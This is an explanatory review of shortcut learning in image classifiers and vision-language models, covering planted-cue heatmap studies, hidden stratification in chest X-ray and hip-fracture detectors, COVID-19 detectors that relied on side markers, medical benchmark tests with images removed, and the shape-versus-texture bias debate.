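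Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) also planted cues, but they tested what happens when the person looking doesn't know what to look for (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*). In each of three datasets (hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs), they added one of three cues to the training images of a single class: a small text tag, stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, they put a hospital tag on the images of children who had not reached puberty.

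To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they added the cue to images that lacked it and that the model had assigned to other classes. The model's spurious score was the share of these images that it then assigned to the cue's class. If 180 of 200 images switched, the score would be 0.90. They counted a model as relying on a cue if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

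They then made heatmaps of tagged images with four gradient-based methods and compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag. The table gives the similarity for two of the three tasks. Values above 0.75 indicate a close match, and unrelated images score close to zero.

| Heatmap method | Hands, model relies on tag | Hands, sound model | Dogs, model relies on tag | Dogs, sound model |
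|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The methods marked the tag when a model relied on it, but also when the model ignored it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better for the sound model than for the flawed one, so a bright tag on a heatmap was poor evidence of a shortcut. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even to someone who knew about it. Ribeiro and colleagues had already pointed out that if a model labels every sepia-toned picture "retro", no set of patches can explain its answers, because the cue is everywhere in the image.

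Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate dog classifiers from 1 (definitely would not recommend) to 5 (definitely would). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned some of them that a model might use spurious cues. Participants saw a model's predictions either alone or with SmoothGrad heatmaps, scores for how strongly chosen concepts affected an answer, or the training images that most influenced it. The table gives the median ratings.

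| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who saw concept scores clearly rejected the flawed model, and only when warned. Concept scores can test only for a cue that someone already suspects and has supplied example images of.

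Still, people who saw the heatmaps rated the flawed model a point lower than the sound one, even without a warning, while people who saw only predictions rated both the same. A median rating of 3 is middling and might not stop anyone from using the model, but it could prompt a closer look. Adebayo and colleagues did not test LRP or LIME, so the result does not apply directly to the heatmaps in the horse and husky cases.

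*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares explanations from models with and without a shortcut and argues, more optimistically, that some types of explanation may be effective even when the cue is unknown. But an engineer usually doesn't have a copy of the model without the shortcut to compare against.

### Confirming a suspicion by editing the image

A heatmap can help engineers choose what to test, even if it doesn't prove that a shortcut exists. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed both of their suspicions by changing the images, first the tag and then the borders of the aeroplane images. Adebayo and colleagues used the same kind of test to decide which of their models were flawed. If a heatmap highlights a tag that the model doesn't use, adding the tag to other images will hardly change the model's predictions, and the engineer can dismiss the false alarm.

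The edit needs a control, because pasting a tag onto a photograph also covers part of the background and creates sharp new edges. An engineer could paste a plain patch of the same size in the same place on a few hundred photographs and compare how often the tag and the patch change the classifier's prediction.

Someone still has to suspect the right cue. In one of their measurements, Adebayo and colleagues assumed that an engineer would see heatmaps only for images without the cue, where a heatmap can't mark it. SpRAy avoids this difficulty if any available image contains the cue, because it covers all of them. The cue must still be visible and confined to part of the picture, as the copyright tag was. SpRAy and the person inspecting its groups would probably both miss a blurred background.

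More recently, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) used LRP on a classifier that had learned to use a watermark to tell smiling faces from unsmiling ones. The heatmaps clearly highlighted the watermark. One also highlighted the person's mouth, so the classifier had not ignored the face altogether.

### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

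The horse classifier learned its shortcut because the tag was correlated with the label "horse". Kauffmann and colleagues (2024) found in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* that models trained without labels also learn shortcuts. They examined CLIP, a medical version of it called PubMedCLIP, and two models trained on images alone, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. All four convert images into lists of numbers that other developers use to build classifiers. Using techniques based on LRP, the researchers traced which parts of two images led a model to treat them as similar, and found that it sometimes did so for the wrong reason.

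Classifiers built on these models lost accuracy when the images changed in plausible ways or when the mix of subgroups shifted. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute whose scientists ran the study, says that common benchmarks do not detect the flaw and that it can spread to every specialised model built on the same foundation model. A classifier trained on carefully checked labels could therefore still inherit a shortcut. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to the way these models learn, so cleaning the data may not be enough to remove it.

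An earlier study, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), found the same effect in models that flag unusual images, such as pictures of faulty products. It compared heatmaps with annotations of the abnormal pixels. Every model it tested sometimes flagged an image for the wrong reason, and the pattern of wrong reasons differed between models. Combining several models reduced the problem, presumably because of these differences.

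### Heatmaps for vision-language models

A user can request a heatmap from a vision-language model such as CLIP for any object, including one that is not in the picture. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) shows that standard heatmap methods applied to CLIP and SigLIP highlight regions even for absent objects, and it proposes a correction that suppresses these false highlights. Requesting a heatmap for an object that is clearly missing is therefore a useful check before trusting a heatmap.

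A correction that removes every heatmap mark for an absent object could also hide shortcuts like the copyright tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues put the tag from the horse photos on a picture of a car, the heatmap for "horse" correctly marked the tag, even though the picture contained no horse. Running the correction on a model trained with a planted tag would show whether it hides the shortcut.

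Models that answer in text can also produce attention maps, which show how strongly the model draws on each part of the image. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) tested whether the shape of these maps predicts a correct answer in three open models, LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL. Across 3,090 examples, the correlation with correctness was 0.001 for the number of clusters in the map and −0.012 for how spread out it was. Neither is distinguishable from zero, although the models did need attention to answer correctly. A concentrated attention map is therefore no reason to trust an answer. These measures ignore which object the attention falls on, so a person might still be able to spot a shortcut by looking at the maps.

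The three models date from 2023 and 2024. For many newer commercial models, outsiders can't compute LRP heatmaps or attention maps because the companies don't release the models' internal values. Outsiders can still edit a photograph and compare the answers, which requires only access to the model and an idea of what to change.

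## Radiologists relabel X-rays and find a missed subgroup

An engineer reading the horse classifier's errors could easily have overlooked the missing copyright tag. In many of a chest X-ray classifier's errors, the missing object was a medical device, so a radiologist who read them noticed its absence.

The classifier was a neural network that detected pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, the radiologist Lauren Oakden-Rayner and three machine-learning researchers examined the network's predictions on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Oakden-Rayner saw that many of the pneumothoraces the network missed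 had no drain, so she labeled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether it had one.

The ROC curve plots the share of sick patients a classifier detects against the share of healthy ones it wrongly flags, at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random sick patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses has an AUC of 0.5.

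The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected treated patients. Doctors have not yet treated the patients without a drain, and an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal. A hospital that used the network to screen new arrivals would mostly see untreated patients.

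Oakden-Rayner's (2021) doctoral thesis, *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, includes the longer 2020 version of the study, which also gives detection rates at a very lenient threshold. At that threshold, half of all X-rays without a pneumothorax cause a false alarm, yet the network still missed 15% of the pneumothoraces without a drain, compared with 1% of those with a drain.

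The published overall AUC, 0.87, is lower than expected from the subgroup AUCs. If the researchers had compared both subgroups with the same X-rays of people without a pneumothorax, the overall AUC would be the weighted mean of the subgroup AUCs, 0.80 × 0.94 + 0.20 × 0.77 = 0.906. They may have used different comparison groups, so the exact size of the gap between the subgroups is uncertain.

The drain may not explain the whole gap, because small untreated pneumothoraces are subtle and radiologists often miss them too. Painting over the drain in a few hundred X-rays, and over an equal-sized patch elsewhere as a control, would show how much the network relied on the drain.

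### Three ways to find a subgroup

The researchers call the problem hidden stratification, meaning that a class contains subgroups nobody has labelled. They compare three ways of finding them.

| Method | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| List subgroups in advance | Experts who define the subgroups and label every test image | Subgroups that nobody thought of, and new diseases or treatments |
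| Audit the errors | An expert who reads the errors and spots a pattern | Rare subgroups, and patterns the expert does not recognise |
| Cluster the images by algorithm | The network's internal numbers for each image, and an expert to inspect the clusters | Subgroups that those numbers do not separate |

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used the first method on a hip-fracture detector, listing fractures by location and by how far the bone had moved. The detector found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of those in the cervical region, the narrow neck of the thigh bone. The researchers also tested a network on limb X-rays labeled only "normal" or "abnormal". Its AUC was 0.98 for implanted metal and 0.76 for worn joints. The researchers did not consider the lower AUC dangerous because worn joints are rarely urgent, so a large gap between subgroups is not always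 serious.

Subgroups are easiest to list when they are based on traits that hospitals already record. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, for example, compares a pneumonia detector's results by sex and finds it modestly but consistently better on men. According to *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*, reporting results separately for subgroups is an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. But *Beyond Metadata* (2026) cautions that the failures that matter to doctors do not always follow recorded traits. CXR14's original labels, for instance, did not mention chest drains.

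The chest-drain case combined error auditing with labelling. Reading the errors suggested the subgroup, but to compare the two groups, Oakden-Rayner still had to label the pneumothoraces that the network had found.

The third method used a standard algorithm to group the images into two to five clusters, based on the list of numbers that the network computes for each image just before its answer. The researchers then looked for a pair of large clusters with very different error rates. On the pneumothorax images, drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error one, so anyone who looked at the two would probably have noticed the difference. The method failed on the limb X-rays, where implanted metal appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

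The researchers used CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small photographs, to study why some subgroups do badly. The set has 20 broad classes, each made up of five narrower ones, and they trained a network on the broad classes only. When they removed three quarters of the dolphin pictures from the training set, accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell only from 69% to 65%. Faulty labels had a similar effect. Giving a quarter of the mountain pictures a random wrong label lowered accuracy on mountains from 90% to 73%, but accuracy on the broad class that contains them fell only from 87% to 82%.

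### The hip-fracture detector that beat the radiologists

Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) later tested the hip-fracture detector much more fully in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, comparing it with five radiologists on 400 hip X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital, half of them with a fracture. The detector's AUC was 0.994, against 0.969 for the radiologists. At its chosen threshold, it found 95.5% of the fractures and correctly cleared 99.5% of the other hips. No doctor in the study found more than 94.5% of the fractures or correctly cleared more than 97.5% of the other hips.

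Part of the model's lead over the radiologists comes from the scoring. Radiologists could answer "likely fracture, needs further imaging", which the main analysis did not count as finding a fracture. Counting it raised the radiologists' AUC to 0.985.

A radiologist reviewed all ten of the detector's errors, nine missed fractures and one false alarm, and found that patients with abnormal bones were overrepresented. The set included six such patients, who had either severe deformities of the hip joint or Paget's disease, which disturbs the structure of bone. The detector was wrong on three of the six, compared with an error rate of 2.5% on the whole set. Nobody had listed abnormal bones as a subgroup beforehand, and the results for the listed subgroups had looked normal.

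Three errors in six cases are compatible with a true error rate of about 12% to 88%. The radiologist also defined the group after seeing the errors, which makes a chance pattern more likely. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that such findings may not be statistically reliable. They see the audit as a way to discover possible dangers, which somebody can then check in data from more patients.

Another missed fracture was surprising because the broken bone had moved well out of place, which a person would easily see. The subgroup results did not reveal this failure. On 74 severely displaced fractures, the detector's AUC was 1.000, compared with 0.946 for the radiologists. The AUC can be perfect even when the detector misses a fracture, because a fracture can score higher than every healthy hip and still fall below the alarm threshold.

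The researchers also made heatmaps, which were often brightest along the inner edge of the neck of the thigh bone. This edge is part of Shenton's line, a smooth curve that radiologists also check. The outer edge was rarely bright, even when the break was clearly visible there. In the missed case, the broken pieces happened to form a similar curve, so the detector may have mistaken the hip for an intact one. The researchers caution that little can be learned from a single error.

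Testing the detector on 81 X-rays from Stanford University Medical Center in California revealed a different problem, which reading the Adelaide errors could not have shown. The AUC was 0.980, almost as high as in Adelaide, but at the same threshold the detector missed 10 of 40 fractures. Lowering the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001 brought the detection rate back to 97.4%, with false alarms on about 12% of the healthy hips. A hospital would therefore have to set the threshold using its own X-rays.

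These failures matter because a late diagnosis of a hip fracture can mean a longer hospital stay and a higher risk of death. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues considered the detector "clinically unusable" at Stanford without a new threshold. The failures on abnormal bones are easier to work around, since a doctor who knows of the weakness can disregard the detector for patients with Paget's disease. In the manuscript in Oakden-Rayner's thesis, the team called the detector more "brittle" than a human.

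*The medical algorithmic audit* (2022) sets out the general procedure behind this work and proposes that developers and hospitals share responsibility for audits. The available records limit what an audit can test. The hip team had no information on patients' race or ethnicity, so they could not check whether the detector worked equally well across those groups.

### COVID-19 detectors that recognised the source

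An X-ray also carries traces of the hospital that made it. In *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture Using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 17,587 hip X-rays to predict fractures, five patient traits and 14 facts about the hospital's procedures, such as the scanner model. They report that the networks could predict all 20, and that they predicted the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00. If one scanner is used for more of the emergency patients, a fracture detector can use traces of that scanner as a spurious cue.

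Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams built training sets that made such shortcuts very likely. They took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and those of other people from another, so any difference between the sources also separated the two classes. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) tested the consequences in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*.

The researchers trained detectors in the same way as the published ones, using 408 positive X-rays gathered from scientific papers and websites, and negatives from CXR14. The detectors did well on new images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Detectors trained on the Valencia images also did badly on the first collection, even though the Valencia positives and negatives came from the same region. According to Physics World's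 *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*, the team audited hundreds of models, so the result does not depend on a single training run.

A classifier's performance can drop at a new hospital for reasons other than brittleness. The Spanish patients had positive laboratory tests, but some might have had no visible signs of the disease on their X-rays, whereas images in scientific papers tend to show clear signs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19. Performance still dropped, and simpler models did no better.

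After testing elsewhere revealed a problem, the researchers examined the images to find the cause. Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, whose style differed between sources. They also highlighted arrows and the edges of the image. The researchers then trained another kind of network to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and vice versa. It made the lungs cloudier, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also added or removed side markers and changed the image borders.

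They confirmed the suspicion by editing X-rays. Swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative image shifted the detectors' outputs in the expected direction, and significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, which suggests that the detectors used the patient's position.

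The image analysis also showed that testing at other hospitals can miss shortcuts. Patients' position differed between positive and negative cases in both collections, so a detector could use that shortcut in Spain as well. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex in both, which would help wherever one sex had more cases. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of the detectors' performance. Half of that performance was lost at the new hospitals, and they attribute some of the rest to shortcuts that also worked there, but do not estimate how much.

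A year into the pandemic, a review found a lack of clinically viable COVID-19 imaging models. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites this review and names shortcut learning as a major reason for the lack.

Developers can look for some of these cues before they train a classifier. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes small networks that each test whether one property, such as sharpness or contrast, separates the positives from the negatives. These networks detected both shortcuts in COVIDx, an early dataset made by computer scientists, and neither in three datasets that medical professionals curated. The method checks only the properties someone chose, so it would not reveal a difference in side markers.

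The underlying mistake still occurs. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* used a dataset pooled from several collections of eye photographs. The researchers discovered that all the images of diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, were 1,024 pixels wide, while nearly all the others were 512. A rule that used only image width separated that disease from the six other classes on 11,221 of 11,223 images. The researchers rebuilt the dataset and reported new results beside the old ones.

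### Taking the image away from chat models

General vision-language models now answer medical questions for which developers once trained a separate classifier. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, a Microsoft Research study, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six of these models on multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question paired a short case description with a medical image, and the researchers tested the models with the image and again without it.

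Clinicians also helped select 175 NEJM questions that should be impossible to answer from the text alone, such as "What is the diagnosis?" Each question has five options, so random guessing would get about 20% right. The table gives accuracy for five of the models.

| Model | NEJM, image | NEJM, no image | JAMA, image | JAMA, no image | 175 questions, image | 175 questions, no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
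| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 84.8% | 74.9% | 67.4% | 37.1% |
| o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 61.7% | 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% | 66.5% | 80.5% | 78.4% | 58.9% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 69.9% | 68.9% | 46.3% | 3.4% |

Most models' JAMA scores hardly change because the text usually contains enough information to answer the questions, as the clinicians who rated the question sets confirmed. A high JAMA score is therefore a poor measure of how well a model reads images.

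GPT-5 correctly answered 66 of the 175 selected questions without seeing the pictures, whereas guessing would get about 35 right. Gu and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised questions available online or learned which answers tend to be correct.

In another experiment that supports this, they replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. This would have made the questions easier if the text had pointed to the diagnosis, but GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20.0%, so it must have relied on the original set of options. With the image, its accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, so it was also using the image.

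Shuffling the options gave a weaker result. GPT-5 got 10 fewer questions right without the image and 8 more with it. Gu and colleagues attribute the loss to shortcuts and the gain partly to chance, but the two changes are about the same size.

For 40 questions, the researchers swapped the picture for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 83.3% to 51.7%, and they infer that models rely on memorised links between pictures and answers. That inference seems too strong, because a model that ignored the new picture would have kept its old answers and scored close to zero. GPT-5 must therefore have responded to the change in about half of the cases. The researchers acknowledge that the new pictures may also have been harder to read.

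The models' explanations were unreliable too. Some described details of an image the model had not received, and others gave faulty reasoning for a correct answer. Such explanations could mislead a doctor who used them to check the model's answer.

### Do the tests resemble clinical work?

Doctors do not choose a diagnosis from five options, and they would normally notice if an X-ray was missing. The instructions also told the models to reply only with an option, which encourages guessing. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the images because it often refused to answer, and Gu and colleagues agree that refusing may be the more cautious response. Doctors' scores on the same 175 questions without the images would be a useful comparison, since doctors might also beat 20% by knowing which diagnoses make good exam questions.

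The "robustness score", in which Gu and colleagues average five tests, has a related problem. On one test, a model loses points if its accuracy falls when the image is missing, but on the test with the 175 questions, it loses points for doing well without the image. A model that properly depended on the image would do badly on the first test and well on the second, so the average is hard to interpret.

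Gu and colleagues reply that clinical work does involve missing and noisy information, and that a benchmark score should not count as proof of readiness. They also report that newer models do modestly better even under the stricter conditions. They tested models from 2024 and 2025, and it is unclear how later models would do.

Gu and colleagues also gave models a task closer to a doctor's work, writing reports on chest X-rays, and compared the findings with those in radiologists' reports. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5 scored 0.140 and the older GPT-4o scored 0.153. MedVERSA, a specialised medical model, has a score of 0.273 on a public leaderboard.

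*Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models for Central Venous Catheter Assessment* compared vision-language models with experienced intensive-care doctors on chest X-rays from intensive care. Doctors use these X-rays to check whether a tube placed in a large vein is in the right position and whether inserting it has caused a pneumothorax. Performance was measured by balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of healthy cases correctly cleared. On findings related to pneumothorax, the doctors scored 0.773 on good-quality images and 0.986 on poor ones. They probably scored higher on poor images because there were few positive cases, which makes all these figures imprecise. The models scored 0.500 on both, no better than a program that answers "no pneumothorax" every time. If 3 patients in 100 had a pneumothorax, that program would have an aggregate accuracy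 of 97%.

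## Images whose shape and texture belong to different objects

Gu and colleagues removed the image to test whether a model needed it. Another method keeps the image but makes two of its cues suggest different answers, so the classifier's choice shows which cue it followed. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used this method in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* to test whether networks recognise objects by shape or texture.

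The networks were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters across the whole image. Many researchers believed that CNNs combine edges into parts, such as wheels, and parts into whole objects. Other results suggested that small patches of surface might be enough to classify an image. BagNet, a network that classifies images from patches of 9 by 9 pixels without using their arrangement, ranked the recorded label in its top five for 70% of ImageNet images.

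Geirhos and colleagues first removed texture by turning photographs of objects into black silhouettes and line drawings. The networks did much worse than people on both. But networks often fail on any kind of picture that was missing from their training, so the result could reflect unfamiliarity as much as a need for texture. They wanted images that contained both shape and texture and looked more like photographs.

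### A cat with elephant skin

They used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface of another. The technique relies on a trained network whose filters each respond to some pattern, such as a stripe or a curve. Let F_ip be the response of filter i at position p. These responses record which patterns appear where, so for a photograph of a cat they capture its outline. For the elephant skin, the technique computes

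G_ij = Σ_p F_ip × F_jp

for every pair of filters. G_ij is large when filters i and j respond in the same places. Because the sum covers all positions, G records which patterns occur together but not where they are. A program then adjusts the pixels of a new image until its F is close to the cat's and its G is close to the elephant skin's. The result has the outline of a cat and the wrinkled grey surface of an elephant.

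The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and clock. They also chose 48 textures, three per category. An animal's texture was a close-up of its skin or fur, while a bottle's was a picture of many bottles side by side. They used only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly, so that unrecognisable source pictures could not explain failures on the mixed images. They made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all. In 80 of these, the shape and texture came from the same category, which left 1,200 cue-conflict images.

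Ten people saw each image for about a fifth of a second, then a burst of visual noise, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The researchers asked them which object they saw and told them there was no right answer. The networks classified the same images, and the researchers converted the networks' labels to the 16 categories, so "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

One of the networks, ResNet-50, gave the original cat photograph a 71% probability of being a tabby cat. When the cat had the texture of elephant skin, the network's top prediction was "Indian elephant" at 64%, and none of its top three predictions was a cat.

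### Computing shape bias

An answer can match the image's shape, its texture or neither. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among those that match one of the two:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a classifier labels 240 of the 1,200 images with the shape's class, 560 with the texture's class and 400 with some other class. Its shape bias is 240 / (240 + 560) = 30%, which leaves out the 400 other answers.

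| | Measured shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Accuracy on ordinary photographs could not have revealed this difference, because a real cat has both the shape and the fur of a cat, so a classifier that relies on either one answers "cat". In the study, both people and networks recognised nearly all the unaltered photographs. The experiment with stars and moons likewise exposed a hidden rule by separating two cues that had always appeared together.

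Unlike a copyright tag or a snowy background, texture is part of the object, as fur is part of a cat. It is therefore not a spurious cue, although Geirhos and colleagues describe relying on it as a possible shortcut. A classifier that relies on texture can fail when the texture is damaged or misleading, as in a noisy photograph or a picture of a leopard-print sofa.

### Retraining on stylised images

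To test whether a network could learn to use shape instead, the researchers made a stylised copy of ImageNet. They used a faster version of style transfer to give each image the surface of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer indicated the class. BagNet's score fell from 70% to 10%, even when it was trained on the stylised images, which confirms that small patches were no longer enough.

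A ResNet-50 trained on the stylised images had a shape bias of 81%, up from 22%. The network's design had not changed, so the preference for texture must have come largely from the training images.

The researchers also tested robustness with a benchmark of 15 kinds of image damage, including noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression. The table shows top-1 accuracy on undamaged ImageNet images and the benchmark's error score, which is lower for more robust networks.

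| ResNet-50 trained on | Top-1 accuracy | Error, all 15 kinds | Error, Gaussian noise | Error, defocus blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 76.1% | 76.7 | 79.8 | 74.7 |
| Stylised images | 60.2% | 77.3 | 71.2 | 88.8 |
| Both | 74.6% | 69.3 | 66.2 | 69.6 |
| Both, then ordinary images again | 76.7% | 73.8 | 75.9 | 71.7 |

Training on stylised images alone made the network more resistant to noise but much worse on blurred images, and its average error was slightly higher than the ordinary network's. Training on both stylised and ordinary images reduced the error for 13 of the 15 kinds of damage. This network was the most robust of the four, but a developer who looked only at top-1 accuracy would have preferred the ordinary one.

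Geirhos and colleagues attribute the robustness to the use of shape, since noise or snow can obscure an object's texture but leave its outline recognisable. The table only partly supports this, because the network trained on stylised images alone had a strong shape bias but was no more robust on average. Stylised training also exposes a network to many different textures, which might help it cope with noise whether or not it uses shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, cite later work suggesting that stylised images can improve robustness independently of shape bias.

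### Answers that match neither cue

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object that shape bias hides how often a classifier recognises either cue. A classifier that names the shape on 8% of images and the texture on 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as one that names the shape on 80% and the texture on 20%. Shape bias can also rise only because the classifier has become worse at recognising textures.

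Geirhos and colleagues mention in a footnote that a substantial fraction of their images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) report in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* that about a third of ResNet-50's answers match neither the shape nor the texture.

The score also depends on which answers researchers allow. Kim and colleagues averaged the results of many CNNs trained on ImageNet. With all 1,000 classes allowed, the networks' answers matched the shape on 4% of images and the texture on 21%. With only the benchmark's preselected classes allowed, the figures were 20% and 30%. The shape bias is therefore 4/25 = 16% in the first case and 20/50 = 40% in the second.

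People have trouble with the images too. When Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both cues in each image, the participants named the shape correctly 78% of the time but the texture only 42% of the time. The original participants had recognised nearly all the textures when shown them alone, so style transfer must have made many of them harder to identify. Some of those participants may have chosen the shape because they couldn't make out the texture, which would inflate the 95.9% figure.

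The same problem affects a control experiment from the original study, in which people tried to ignore the shape and name the texture. Their shape bias was still about 70%, which Geirhos and colleagues took to mean that people find shape very hard to ignore. The result could also have arisen because people didn't recognise the textures. Repeating the analysis on only the images where people can name both cues would help separate the two explanations.

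### Removing one feature at a time

Burgert and colleagues make three objections to how the original experiment set shape against texture. The texture pictures also contain colours and small shapes, such as parts of outlines. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, which gives a network more of it to detect. And people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

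A control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues lends some support to the second objection. They cut the silhouette of one object out of the texture of another and left the background white. The networks still tended to favour texture, but less strongly.

Instead of setting two cues in conflict, Burgert and colleagues weakened one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. They used 800 ImageNet photographs from the same 16 categories and altered them in four ways:

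- To disrupt the overall shape, they cut the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To disrupt local shape, such as the outline of an ear, they did the same with a 6-by-6 grid.
- To reduce texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

Twenty people classified the images by clicking category names instead of icons. The table shows the share of original accuracy that people and networks kept after each change.

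| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was reduced but only 28% when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no inherent texture bias and depend mainly on local shape. Better training considerably reduced this dependence in ResNet-50, and CLIP's results were closest to those of people.

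However, the changes differ in strength. By the researchers' own measurements, a bilateral filter with nearly the same settings leaves about 52% of an image's texture, while shuffling a 6-by-6 grid leaves about 18% of its shape. A filter that left only about 18% of the texture might have reduced ResNet-50's accuracy by far more than a fifth.

Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet. To measure their effect, the researchers copied only the grid lines from shuffled images onto intact ones. With an 8-by-8 grid, the lines alone reduced the basic ResNet-50 to 54% of its original accuracy, compared with 7% for full shuffling. The false edges therefore account for only part of the loss of accuracy.

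The choice of photographs may also affect the results. The researchers mostly picked those that a ResNet-50 had classified with the most confidence. Such photographs probably contain several strong cues, which would make them easier to classify when one cue is removed.

### Preference and reliance

Cue-conflict images show which cue a classifier prefers when two cues disagree, while removing a feature shows how much the classifier needs it. A network might recognise any animal equally well by its fur or its outline, but go by the fur whenever the two disagree. Its shape bias would be 0%, yet removing the fur's texture would not lower its accuracy. ResNet-50 could therefore prefer texture and still do fairly well when much of it is removed.

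Part of the disagreement is about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues classify a picture of many bottles as a texture, even though each bottle has a shape. If a network answers "bottle" because it detected the necks of bottles, they record a texture answer, whereas Burgert and colleagues would say it used local shape. Both studies are consistent with ResNet-50 depending heavily on small details. But people kept 96.5% of their accuracy under the 3-by-3 shuffling, so they can also manage without an object's overall outline, which complicates the contrast between them and the network.

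Which feature matters most also depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended much more on texture than networks trained on everyday photographs. Networks trained on medical images tended to depend more on colour.

Kim and colleagues propose a third design, which presents each cue on its own. They took white outlines from ten classes with distinctive shapes, such as clocks and hourglasses, and patches of surface from ten classes with distinctive textures, such as strawberries and cheetahs. They ranked all 1,000 ImageNet classes by the network's scores and computed

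sensitivity = (1/N) × Σ 1/r_i

where N is the number of images and r_i is the rank of the correct class for image i. An image adds 1 to the sum if the correct class comes first, 0.5 if it comes second and 0.01 if it comes hundredth. Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of texture and shape sensitivity. For ResNet-50 it was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

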